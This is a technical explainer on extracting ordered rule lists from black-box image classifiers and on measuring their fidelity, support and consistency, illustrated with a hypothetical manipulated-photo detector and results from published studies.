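# Rule lists extracted from black-box image classifiers: fidelity, support and what they show about the model

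## What an extracted rule list is

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements that ends in a default answer. A reader starts at the top, and the first statement whose condition holds gives the answer. An extracted rule list is fitted to the behaviour of another model, usually a neural network too large to read, so that a person can roughly predict the network's answers from a few lines of text. Here the other model is an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "bedroom" or "kitchen", or "manipulated" or "authentic".

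Take an invented detector of manipulated photographs. It labels each image "manipulated" or "authentic", and the list extracted from it reads:

> If a blurred edge surrounds a face, manipulated;
> else if noise differs between regions, manipulated;
> else authentic.

Noise here means the fine grain that a camera leaves in a picture. A patch pasted from another photograph often has a different grain from its surroundings. The detector and the list are hypothetical, but people do want such lists. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), the outline of a public competition, notes that most benchmarks for these detectors require only a "real" or "fake" label, while fact-checkers and moderators need to know why an image is suspicious.

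### What the classifier returns

The classifier receives an image as numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. It computes a score for every class and reports the class with the highest score. *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) writes the classifier as a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, and its label as $y^{*} = \arg\max_y f_y(x)$. A rule list imitates only the label, so it does not distinguish an image that the invented detector barely calls manipulated from one that it calls manipulated with near certainty.

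Someone with query-only access can submit images to a classifier and read its answers, but cannot see the numbers the network computes in between. Vasu and colleagues treat the classifier as a "scoring oracle" that returns scores for every query, while other methods need only labels. Outsiders usually have only query access, since few companies will publish a model just so that others can explain it. They can still blur the background of a photograph, submit it again and see whether the answer changes, which a fixed collection of labelled photographs would not reveal.

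An extracted rule list should reproduce the model's answers, whether they are right or wrong. *CFIRE* (2025), which describes a method for extracting rules from any classifier, states that its rules explain the predicted class, not the true one. If the invented detector wrongly flags soft-focus wedding portraits as manipulated, a good list flags them too.

### Lists, sets, trees and formulas

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, gave the definition that later work still uses. A list is a sequence of pairs $(f_1, v_1), \dots, (f_r, v_r)$. Each condition $f_j$ joins yes-or-no statements about the object, or their negations, with "and". Each $v_j$ is an answer, 0 or 1. The list's answer for an object $x$ is the $v_j$ paired with the first condition that is true of $x$. The last condition, $f_r$, is always true, so every object gets exactly one answer. *Computing the Collection of Good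 Models for Rule Lists* (2022) allows any set of labels in place of 0 and 1, which a classifier with more than two classes requires.

Each rule below the first applies only to images that no earlier rule matched. The second line of the invented list therefore applies to images where no blurred edge surrounds a face *and* noise differs between regions, and quoting it without the first line misstates the list. The order of these two rules doesn't affect the list's answers, because both rules give the same one. Swapping them would only change which rule classifies an image that matches both. But suppose somebody added the rule "if the whole photograph is out of focus, authentic". At the top of the list, it would label an out-of-focus portrait as authentic even if the face had a blurred edge around it. If it were second, the blurred-edge rule would already have classified that portrait. Rivest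 describes a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come early and the general pattern late.

A rule set has no order, and its great attraction is that each rule can be read by itself. However, an image may match no rule, or it may match two rules that disagree. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) counts both as errors. It also gives a toy data set of eight items for which the smallest perfect rule set has size 11 and the smallest perfect list has size 7, where size is the total number of statements and answers. Rules that can never overlap would avoid the disagreements, but *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) points out that each rule then usually becomes much longer.

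A formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, is an OR of ANDs. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) uses such a formula as a rule set in which every rule leads to the same answer, and an object gets that answer if it meets at least one rule. Written this way, the invented list classifies an image as manipulated if a blurred edge surrounds a face OR noise differs between regions, and as authentic otherwise. With more than two classes, the usual practice is to write one formula per class. A photograph can then satisfy the formulas for both "bedroom" and "living room", and *CFIRE* explicitly allows such overlaps.

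A decision tree tests one condition at a time, and either result may lead to another test. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is one rule. In a rule list, testing stops at the first condition that is met. Rivest notes that lists therefore have a simpler structure than trees, but the condition at each step can be more complicated.

To convert an OR of ANDs into a rule list, turn each AND into a rule with the answer yes and make the default no. A tree with yes-or-no answers can be converted the same way after writing an AND for each end point labelled yes. Converting a list into an OR of ANDs can make the conditions longer. For example, each condition in the list "if $x_1$, no; else if $x_2$, yes; else if $x_3$, yes; else no" contains a single statement, but the equivalent OR of ANDs is "($x_2$ and not $x_1$) or ($x_3$ and not $x_1$)", because each AND has to include the exception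 for $x_1$.

*Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) gives an extreme example. Its output is "yes" when either $x_1$ holds or all the remaining statements hold, but not both. A list can express this with at most two statements in any condition, whereas an OR of ANDs needs at least one condition that mentions every statement. So a list can be much shorter than the equivalent formula, but its reader has to keep the earlier exceptions in mind. The note also repaired Rivest's proof that lists with conditions of at most a given length can express everything that formulas with the same limit can, and more. The theorem was true, but his proof relied on a false claim.

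The word "list" in a paper is no guarantee of order. Vasu and colleagues produce an ordered "explanation list" with a default, but they also produce an OR of ANDs for each class and call that an "unordered list". Their formula for the class "bedroom" shows how much the difference matters. Each combination of objects comes with the share of bedroom images that it explains:

| Objects in the image | Share of bedroom images |
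|---|---|
| bed | 26% |
| wall and bed | 25% |
| wall and background | 7% |
| wall and sofa | 5% |
| wall | 4% |
| wall, floor and bed | 3% |

The 25% for the second line are images in which the bed alone was not enough to keep the classifier's score high and the wall had to be visible too. Vasu and colleagues do not intend the lines to be read as an ordered list or as ordinary logic. Under either reading, the second line would add nothing, since any image with a wall and a bed already matches "bed". A formula containing "wall" would also match many kitchens, and they built the ordered version as well because of overlaps like this.

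Some rule models combine ordered and unordered rules. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) classes RIPPER and C4.5Rules, two older rule-learning programs, as ordered lists of rule sets, meaning that the groups of rules have an order but the rules inside each group do not. Before using a published "rule list", it helps to check whether the first matching rule decides the prediction and whether there is a default.

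### One image or all of them, answers or internals

A local explanation concerns a single image, while a global one covers the model's behaviour over a whole collection. Heatmaps that colour the influential parts of a photograph are local. So is LIME, a widely used method that makes small changes to one input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). According to Vasu and colleagues, somebody who asks "why was my photo labelled this way?" wants a local explanation, while an auditor looking for systematic bias wants a global one.

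A rule list is a global explanation of the model. It also provides a local explanation for each image, namely the rule that applied to it. But that rule explains the list's answer, and the model may have reached its answer differently.

Extraction methods also differ in the information they use. Ming and colleagues use the standard terms *pedagogical* for methods that learn only from the model's inputs and outputs, as a pupil learns from a teacher's answers, and *decompositional* for methods that use the model's internal structure, such as a network's weights. They call a method *eclectic* if it combines the two approaches or fits neither.

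Examining a network's internal activity can reveal evidence that is missing from its answers. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) breaks down the internal activity of a deepfake detector and reports that the detector responds to misaligned geometry and blurred boundaries. The blurred boundaries are close to the first rule of the invented list. But this kind of analysis needs full access to the network, and a method built for one type of network may not work on another. Sawant and Krejčí also warn that finding information in a network's inner layers does not explain how the network uses it to reach an output.

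The label "black-box" also needs checking. *Beyond Local Explanations* (Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) presents a black-box method for image classifiers, and the method's central search needs only the classifier's scores. But another step transfers part names from hand-labelled images to unlabelled ones, and for this the paper recommends using the classifier's own intermediate outputs, with a separate pre-trained network as the fallback. Someone who can only query the classifier would have to use the fallback.

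### From tables to images

Rivest's 1987 work on decision lists concerned which kinds of yes-or-no function a program can learn efficiently from examples, and he proved that lists with conditions of bounded length are among them. The link to explaining neural networks came in the 1990s. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) changed rule extraction from a search through possible rules to a learning problem in which the algorithm queries the network. Their next system, TREPAN, presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, produced a decision tree and worked with any network design, whereas several earlier methods had assumed that each hidden unit behaves roughly like an on-off switch. In 2018 Ming and colleagues extracted ordered lists from the input-output behaviour of classifiers and displayed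 them as a matrix for doctors and other experts with little training in machine learning. In 2026 Vasu and colleagues applied the ordered form to photographs in their explanation lists.

TREPAN's four test problems had between 13 and 64 features each. One was about votes in the US Congress and another was about heart disease. Every column in a table like that already has a name, so the program can write a rule about the columns directly as a readable sentence.

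A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers, none of which means much on its own. "If the red value of pixel (80, 112) exceeds 140, then the image is manipulated" is a valid rule, but it is useless because a slight movement of the camera puts a different part of the scene on that pixel. *Beyond Local Explanations* mentions an earlier attempt to explain the recognition of handwritten digits with logical formulas, and attributes its failure on large images to the use of pixels in the formulas' basic statements.

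In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) observe that a region highlighted in a heatmap can contain several attributes, and that the highlight does not show which of them matters or whether it was the presence or absence of something that counted. Their example is a green metallic bee, which an entomologist identifies by its green head and thorax, the pollen on its hind legs, and the lack of a fuzzy body and of dense hair on the hind legs. A bright patch over the hind legs could mean that pollen is present or that dense hair is absent.

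The words therefore have to come from outside the model. Somebody must choose a vocabulary of predicates, which are statements such as "contains a bed" that are true or false of an image. A person or a program must then decide which predicates hold for each image. For pictures of rooms and streets, Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli used a public data set with labels for 150 objects and parts. For birds and cars, they labelled 15% of the images in each class by hand, using nine names per data set, such as "beak", "wings" and "tail" for the birds.

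Either step can spoil a list even when its rules look sensible. If the program that looks for blurred edges around faces misses half of them, the example list will give wrong answers even though its rules read the same. And if the detector responds to something the vocabulary has no word for, no list built from that vocabulary can include it.

### What a reader may want from the list

One use of a rule list is to predict what the detector will answer for a new photograph without running it. Only fidelity matters for this use, meaning the share of images on which the list and the model agree. The list doesn't have to be right about what the photographs show, and it doesn't have to be short if a computer applies the rules. When people make the predictions, researchers can measure how well they do. *AtomEx* (2026) describes a user study with a scorecard, which is similar to a rule list but adds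 up points for visible parts. Participants studied a scorecard and six solved examples, then predicted whether the classifier would answer yes or no for each of eight new photographs. The tasks covered prairie chickens, beagles and school buses.

Length matters a great deal to someone who wants to understand the model at a glance. Ming and colleagues found that extracted lists can run to a few hundred rules, which is too many to take in even though each rule is readable, so they filter the list before showing it. A shorter list usually agrees with the model less often. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) repeats the sensible advice to judge an extraction method over the whole range of this trade-off instead of at one convenient point.

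The most ambitious use is to learn which features the model relies on. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) requires a perfect explainer to make the same decisions as the model on all data, base them on the same features, and rank those features in the same order of importance. A list can meet the first requirement and fail the other two. *AtomEx* calls its scorecards surrogate explanations and "not verified causal accounts". Mirhaji and colleagues, whose rules come from experts and not from the model, likewise say that a selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process. The invented detector might respond to compression marks that happen to occur wherever a face has a blurred edge, and never to the blur itself. The extracted list would still read the same and match the detector's answers just as often.

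## Measuring how well the list agrees with the model

To find out how often a rule list matches a model, run both on the same images and count. For a collection of images $X$, a model $F$ and a rule list $R$, Ming and colleagues define fidelity as

$$\text{fidelity}(R) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}[F(x) = R(x)]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two answers are the same and 0 when they differ, so the formula gives the share of images on which the list and the model agree. It doesn't use true labels, so an auditor can measure fidelity on any set of photographs without knowing which ones somebody altered.

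Accuracy is counted the same way as fidelity, but against the true label instead of the model's answer, and the two can differ greatly. If a list also flags 50 of the soft-focus wedding portraits that the invented detector wrongly flags, its fidelity on those 50 is 100% and its accuracy is 0%. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, warns about this difference for surrogates in general and recommends assessing accuracy separately.

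With two classes, the model's accuracy and the list's agreement with it limit how accurate the list can be, because exactly one of the list and the model is right whenever they disagree. If the model is right on a share $a$ of the images and the list agrees with it on a share $\phi$, the list's accuracy is between $|a + \phi - 1|$ and $1 - |a - \phi|$. For example, if a detector is right on 90% of images and a list agrees with it on 90%, the list could be right on anywhere from 80% to 100% of them.

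Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, report fidelity and accuracy for nine data sets. In one, a model predicted the gender of a social network's users from profile ratings with 82.71% accuracy. A set of rules agreed with the model on only 77.18% of users but was correct for 94.38%. Ramon and colleagues sensibly conclude that the task doesn't need a black box. They report a fidelity of 93.12% and an accuracy of 99.63% for another set of rules for the same social network. But if the model is 82.71% accurate, rules with that fidelity can be at most 89.6% accurate. If all three figures come from the same test users, at least one is wrong.

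In Vasu and colleagues' study of room and street pictures, the explanation list gave the same answer as the classifier for 75.69% of validation images with one network and 73.51% with another. Their table labels this measure "accuracy", although they explain in the text that it is agreement with the classifier. They note that the classifier is about 90% accurate and conclude that the list explains about 85% of its behaviour. This adjustment isn't justified, because a list can agree with a model on every image however often the model is wrong. The 76% is already the share of the classifier's answers that the list reproduces.

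### The invented list on 1,000 images

The hypothetical detector and its list are both run on 1,000 photographs that were not used to build the list. The detector classifies 300 of them as manipulated.

| Part of the list that gives the answer | Detector: manipulated | Detector: authentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, blurred edge: manipulated | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Rule 2, noise differs: manipulated | 120 | 30 | 150 |
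| Default: authentic | 66 | 664 | 730 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The list and the detector agree on 114 + 120 + 664 = 898 images, so the fidelity is 0.898. This is less impressive given that a list with no rules, only the default "authentic", would agree with the detector on 700 images and score 0.70.

The two rules reduce the number of disagreements from 300 to 102. Burger expresses this kind of comparison as a score called Target-Model Skill:

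$$1 - \frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

Here $D$ is the average squared difference from the model's output $f$, calculated for both the surrogate $g$ and a reference predictor $r$. A score of 1 means exact agreement with the model, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means the surrogate matches the model less closely than the reference does. Burger applies the score to probabilities. If yes-or-no answers are coded as 1 and 0, $D$ is the share of cases where the predictor disagrees with the model, and the invented list scores 1 − 0.102/0.300 = 0.66.

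Agreement also varies with the detector's answer. The list gives the same answer for 664 of the 700 images that the detector calls authentic (95%), but for only 234 of the 300 that the detector calls manipulated (78%). The 78% matters much more to somebody who wants to know why the detector flags photographs, because the list does not explain the other 66 flagged images. Better rules might cover some of them, but others may depend on something that the vocabulary cannot express.

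Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for agreement by chance. The list answers "manipulated" for 27% of the images and the detector does so for 30%. If their answers were unrelated, both would be "manipulated" on 0.27 × 0.30 = 8.1% of images and both "authentic" on 0.73 × 0.70 = 51.1%, which makes a chance agreement of 0.592. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

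$$\kappa = \frac{0.898 - 0.592}{1 - 0.592} = 0.75$$

The threshold for a good kappa is a convention. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines networks that make predictions from tables of data, accepts a simple rule as a faithful stand-in for a model only if kappa is at least 0.8 on held-out data. The invented list would fall just short of that threshold.

### When one class is rare

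All these figures depend on the share of test images that the detector flags. In the next table, only that share changes. The invented list's agreement stays at 78% for flagged images and 94.9% for the rest.

| Share the detector flags | Fidelity of the list | Always answering "authentic" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.898 | 0.700 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.864 | 0.500 | 0.73 |

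The list's fidelity is highest in the top row, but the default alone agrees with the detector more often there than the list does. This could well happen with a detector that screens ordinary uploads, since most of them are unaltered.

One of Ramon and colleagues' models picked out newsgroup posts about atheism, which made up 4.24% of the data. The extracted rules had a fidelity of 96.38%, but always answering "no" would have scored about 95.8%. The rules for another model, which predicted which Flickr pictures would be popular, captured almost nothing about its predictions, since their fidelity was 63.23% and always answering "no" would have scored about 63.1%.

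To expose such cases, they also compute an "f-score fidelity", the harmonic mean of the fraction of the surrogate's "yes" answers that the model also gives and the fraction of the model's "yes" answers that the surrogate also gives. It was 32.68% for the newsgroup rules and 0.84% for the Flickr rules. When they gave the rule learner broader features, made by grouping related ones, plain fidelity on Flickr rose by 20 points to 83.69%, while f-score fidelity rose to 78.09%. Plain fidelity alone would have understated the change from a useless set of rules to a useful one.

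For the invented list, the two shares are 234/270 = 0.867 and 234/300 = 0.78, which gives an f-score of 0.82. The same calculation for "authentic" gives 0.93, so the score means little unless the paper states which class it treats as "yes". The best remedy is to publish the table of counts, which takes up a few lines and lets readers calculate every figure given so far in this section except accuracy.

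### How far to trust the figure

Fidelity must be measured on images that the extraction method has not used. A list with one very specific rule per image could agree with the model on every image used to build it and fail on the next one. Ramon and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. As they gave the rule learner more grouped features to choose from, fidelity on unseen data usually rose up to a point and then fell, so they chose the number of features on one part of the data and measured the final fidelity on another. With photographs, crops of the same picture or frames of the same video should also stay on one side of the split, since otherwise the "unseen" images are near-copies of seen ones.

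Even a clean test set is only a sample. With $n$ images and a measured fidelity $\hat{p}$, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$$

For the invented list, the interval is 0.898 ± 0.019, or about 0.88 to 0.92. The 78% agreement on flagged images was measured on only 300 images, so its interval is wider, from about 0.73 to 0.83. Halving the width of either interval takes four times as many images.

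The usual interval relies on an approximation that works poorly for small samples or for fidelities close to 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size. It says that the probability of the measured fidelity being off by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting that bound to 0.05 with $n$ = 1,000 gives $t$ = 0.043, so the interval runs from about 0.855 to 0.941. This is more than twice as wide as the usual interval, but the method extends easily to the common case where someone extracts 20 lists, tests them all on the same 1,000 images and keeps the best. Dividing the 0.05 equally among the 20 lists makes the bound hold for all of them at once and raises $t$ to 0.058.

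These calculations treat the list as fixed. Extraction methods often involve random choices, so a second run may produce a different list with a different fidelity. Ming and colleagues ran each setting ten times, tested on a held-out quarter of the data, and reported the mean and standard deviation. For a neural network with four hidden layers, mean fidelity was 94.0% with a standard deviation of 3.7 points on a small wine data set, and 93.2% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a much larger income data set. A single run on the wine data could easily have given 90% or 98%.

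The interval from 0.88 to 0.92 applies only to photographs from the same source as the 1,000 test images. If those came from a news agency, agreement could fall outside that interval for pictures that people have compressed and forwarded by phone, where the noise may look quite different. The only way to find out is to collect such pictures and run the test again, which takes little work because they don't need true labels.

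Fidelity is best reported separately for each source of images, since an average can hide low fidelity in one of them. Burger demonstrated this with a small neural network that separated two classes of points on a plane. A simple surrogate imitated the network around each of 50 points near the boundary between the classes. The average squared disagreement was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point the surrogate was meant to explain. Only 4.3% of the test points lay that close, so they hardly affected the average. Burger's surrogates are local and the data have two features, but the same arithmetic applies to a rule list, whose overall fidelity is the average of its fidelities in each group of images, weighted by group size.

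### Other measures called fidelity

Many papers use "fidelity" to mean something other than how well a list agrees with the model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) offers the most useful division of fidelity measures. Some test how well an explanation predicts the model's output. Others change the parts of the input that the explanation names and record how the output responds.

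Papers measure agreement on different scales, so a fidelity of 0.10 could be very good or very poor depending on the measure. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate accounts for, and higher is better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports the root-mean-square error between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and lower is better. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity itself as a loss, so lower fidelity is better, which the paper acknowledges is somewhat paradoxical.

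The images used to measure agreement may also differ between studies. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) measures how often a small decision tree agrees with an image classifier, but only on artificial variations of the one image being explained. A tree can score high on these variations and still agree poorly with the classifier across a whole collection.

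The measures that change the input usually come as a pair, Fid+ and Fid−. Take an image $x$ of class $y$ and a set $S$ of parts that the explanation names. Vasu and colleagues blur parts of the image and compare the classifier's score $f_y$ before and after:

$$\text{Fid}^{+} = \frac{f_y(x \text{ without } S)}{f_y(x)}, \qquad \text{Fid}^{-} = \frac{f_y(\text{only } S)}{f_y(x)}$$

If the named parts matter, the score should drop sharply without them, so a low Fid+ is good. If those parts are enough for the model's prediction, the score should stay high when everything else is blurred, so a high Fid− is also good.

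Other papers keep the names but change the formulas. *MEGAN* (2022), which explains networks that process graphs such as molecules, subtracts the new score from the old one instead of dividing, so a high Fid+ is good. *Zorro* (2021), also about graphs, discusses versions that record only whether the answer changed. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) averages such changes over many inputs. In *Shapley in Context* (2026), the "minus" measure is the change in the model's prediction after removing a chosen number of the least important features.

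A made-up example shows the confusion. A detector gives a portrait a score of 0.90 for "manipulated", and it classifies any image with a score above 0.5 as manipulated. The portrait's score is 0.20 with its blurred edge hidden and 0.85 with only that edge visible.

| Formula | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|
| New score divided by old | 0.22 (lower is better) | 0.94 (higher is better) |
| Old score minus new | 0.70 (higher is better) | 0.05 (lower is better) |
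| Did the answer change? | 1 (higher is better) | 0 (lower is better) |

Every row describes the same good result. Comparing the 0.94 with a 0.05 from another paper, or either number with the rule list's fidelity of 0.898, would be meaningless.

Fid+ and Fid− also measure something different from agreement. On a data set of objects with labelled parts, Vasu and colleagues' explanations for one network had an average Fid− of 0.961, so the named parts alone kept nearly all of the score. Yet the rule list they built for the same network and data agreed with the network on only 50.32% of validation images. Fid− measures whether certain parts are enough in a single image. A wall may be enough for the network to recognize one bedroom, but a general rule that predicts "bedroom" from a wall would also match kitchens. Fid− is also high partly because the method selects groups of objects that keep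 at least 95% of the score in the image they come from.

Agreement cannot show whether a list names parts that the model ignores. The second family of measures, which involves hiding the parts, might show this and is therefore useful, but it also has weaknesses.

The main problem with measuring fidelity by removing parts of an image is that the altered image looks unnatural. *F-Fidelity* (2024) points out that images with blacked-out patches hardly resemble those the model learned from, so its answers to them may be unreliable even when the explanation is good. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested existing measures on decision trees, whose reasons can be read directly, so a sound measure should have given a perfect score. All of them gave far worse scores. In a case study on graphs, *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*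 (2023) compared the correct explanation with one that contained no information about the label. The measure Fid+ was about the same for both, and Fid− was better for the uninformative one.

An explanation can also easily get a good Fid+ for the wrong reason. *Zorro* notes that an explanation consisting of the complete input already achieves the maximum. For a photograph, this means naming the whole picture as the evidence and then deleting it. *MEGAN* has a useful check for tasks where the model predicts a number, which compares the Fid+ of an explanation with the average for ten random selections of the same size. This shows how much of the score a random selection would get, much as the bare default shows how much of a rule list's score is possible without its other rules.

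### Setting the error rate in advance

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, let the user choose an explanation's fidelity in advance, whereas researchers usually build the explanation and then measure its fidelity. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold on one batch of examples so that the error rate on new examples stays below a chosen limit. Fidelity here means that the classifier gives the same answer when given only the region the explanation keeps, so the measure belongs with Fid−.

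The method starts from a heatmap that gives every pixel an importance score. For each image in a calibration set, it finds the highest threshold at which the pixels above it are still enough for the classifier to give its original answer. If the user asks for 95%, it then picks a single threshold low enough for about 95% of the calibration images. For a new image, it keeps every pixel above that threshold. Alkhatib and Lowry prove that the probability of leaving out a feature needed for the answer is then at most 5%, provided that the new image and the calibration images are independent draws from the same source. Calibration requires no true labels or correct explanations.

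In experiments, the method came close to its 95% target but often missed it. With FastSHAP, a quick way of producing heatmaps, and patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels, the kept region preserved the classifier's answer for 96% of test images in Imagenette (a ten-class set of photographs), 93% in a set of animal pictures and 90.5% in a set of cats and dogs labelled by breed. With single pixels, the Imagenette figure was 84.8%. The breed set had 2,733 test images, so the sampling error is about one point, too small to explain the 4.5-point shortfall. A likely reason is that the proof covers only the loss of needed features. A threshold low enough for most images keeps more of a given image than its answer requires, and the extra regions may lead the classifier to choose another class.

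The size of the region matters as much as the percentage. At the 95% setting, the kept region covered 24% of the average animal picture but 95% of the average flower picture. The flower explanations keep nearly the whole image, which is the loophole *Zorro* describes.

Alkhatib and Lowry mention earlier work that used conformal prediction to guarantee the fidelity of rules extracted from models that predict numbers, and note that such methods mostly apply to tables, not images. A finished rule list for a classifier does not need conformal prediction. With 1,000 fresh images, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound gives 95% confidence that the invented list's fidelity is at least 0.859, again assuming that future photographs come from the same source.

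## Measuring support, coverage and consistency

The invented list's fidelity of 0.898 is an average over two rules and a default, and says little about any one of them. Two further figures describe a single rule. Its support is the share of images that satisfy its conditions. Its consistency is the share of those images on which the model gives the rule's answer. For a rule with condition $c$ and answer $v$, a model $F$ and a collection of images $X$:

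$$\text{support} = \frac{|\{x \in X : c(x)\}|}{|X|}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{|\{x \in X : c(x) \text{ and } F(x) = v\}|}{|\{x \in X : c(x)\}|}$$

Rule 1, about blurred edges, matches 120 of the 1,000 photographs, and the detector classifies 114 of them as manipulated. The rule's support is therefore 12% and its consistency is 95%. Like fidelity, both can be calculated without true labels.

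The coverage of a whole list is the share of images to which at least one rule other than the default applies. Here it is 270 out of 1,000, or 27%. The two rules agree with the detector on 86.7% of those images and the default agrees on 91.0% of the rest, so the fidelity is 0.27 × 0.867 + 0.73 × 0.910 = 0.898. Low coverage isn't a fault in itself, since the detector calls most of these photographs authentic and so does the default. But coverage can show when nearly all of a list's fidelity comes from the default.

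### Order changes the figures

Rule 2, about uneven noise, classifies 150 images in the list, and the detector agrees on 120 of them. Tested by itself on all 1,000 photographs, the rule matches 220 images, and the detector agrees on 188. The additional 70 images also have a blurred edge, so rule 1 classifies them first, and the detector flags 68 of them.

| Rule | Images | Agreements | Support | Consistency |
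|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, alone or first | 120 | 114 | 12% | 95% |
| Rule 2, alone | 220 | 188 | 22% | 85% |
| Rule 2, after rule 1 | 150 | 120 | 15% | 80% |
| Rule 1, after rule 2 | 50 | 46 | 5% | 92% |

The 85% describes how the detector treats photographs with uneven noise, while the 80% describes how far to trust the list when rule 2 gives the answer. A report should state which one it gives. Supports measured in list order always add up to the coverage, but here the supports measured alone add up to 34%, which is more than the coverage, because the 70 shared images are counted twice.

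*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) defines both versions of support and calls the second the support "in the context of" the earlier rules. The percentages in Vasu and colleagues' ordered explanation lists are also of the second kind, since each is the share of images that a rule explains and no earlier rule does.

Swapping the two rules changes the figures for both but none of the list's answers. The 70 shared images are counted for whichever rule comes first, so a large support in list order is poor evidence that a rule matters more than the others.

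In an unordered rule set, each rule is measured only on its own. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026) reduces conflicts in such sets by removing rules that contribute little or overlap with rules for another class.

### The same words for different quantities

*Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2019) defines support as a number of cases instead of a share. *Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) does the same and calls the cases that a rule matches its "support set". Vasu and colleagues use "support set" for the images from which they build the list, not the validation images. The support set of rule 1 is therefore 120 photographs in Peng and colleagues' sense, but in Vasu and colleagues' sense it is every photograph used in the extraction, whether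 or not any rule matches it. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) uses the term as in probability theory, where "full support" means that every possible value of every feature has a probability above zero.

"Coverage" often refers to a single rule. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), it is the share of test cases that one rule matches, which is support in the sense used here. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain one prediction at a time and calculate a rule's coverage on altered versions of the input. *MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, does the same. For an image classifier, 20% coverage measured this way means that the rule holds for a fifth of the altered versions of one image, and it may hold for hardly any other images.

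Consistency has the most names. Ribeiro and colleagues call it precision, again measured on altered inputs. In association-rule mining, which looks for items that often occur together in large tables, it is called confidence and depends on the rule's direction. In *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024) produce rules of the form "if the class is manipulated, then there is a blurred edge". The confidence of such a rule is the share of the class that has the property. For the invented detector, this is 114 of 300, or 38%, while the ordinary rule, which goes from the blurred edge to the class, has a consistency of 95%.

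Koriche and Bounia's "relevance" is close to consistency but gives lower numbers. It is the probability that the model gives the same label to two random inputs that agree on a chosen set of features. If the model labels 95% of a group "manipulated", two random members get the same label with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

### Why a few matching images prove little

Suppose a rule matches three photographs in the sample and the detector gives the rule's answer for all three, so the measured consistency is 100%. If the true consistency, over all photographs from the same source, is $p$, the chance of three agreements out of three is $p^3$. This is 5% when $p$ = 0.37, so the true consistency can only be said, with 95% confidence, to be at least 37%. The invented detector flags 30% of all photographs, so a rule that predicted a flag but was unrelated to the detector's decisions would have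 a consistency of about 30%, almost as high as that lower limit.

For $n$ agreements out of $n$, the lower bound is $0.05^{1/n}$:

| Matching images, all in agreement | True consistency is at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 97% |

The bound assumes independent images, and frames from one video are not independent. Alkhatib and colleagues point out that nobody can really verify a very specific rule, because too few test cases match it.

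### Keeping the best of thousands of rules

The table also assumes that somebody chose the rule before looking at the results. Extraction programs instead try many rules and keep those that perform best. A vocabulary of 40 predicates yields 10,700 conditions of one to three predicates, even without negations.

If 10,000 candidate rules each match three images and have no connection with the detector's decisions, each has a 0.3³ = 2.7% chance of perfect agreement, so about 270 of them will look perfect. Requiring ten matching images reduces the expected number to 0.06. But a minimum support gives less protection against mediocre rules. Of 10,000 rules with a true consistency of 80% that match 20 images each, about 115 will still have an observed consistency of 100%.

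One remedy is again to divide the 5% error among all the candidates. A rule then needs 238 agreements out of 238 to establish a consistency of 95%, instead of 59 out of 59. It is usually better to pick the rule first and then measure it again on fresh images, where the ordinary bound applies. If several rules are retested, the 5% has to be divided only among them.

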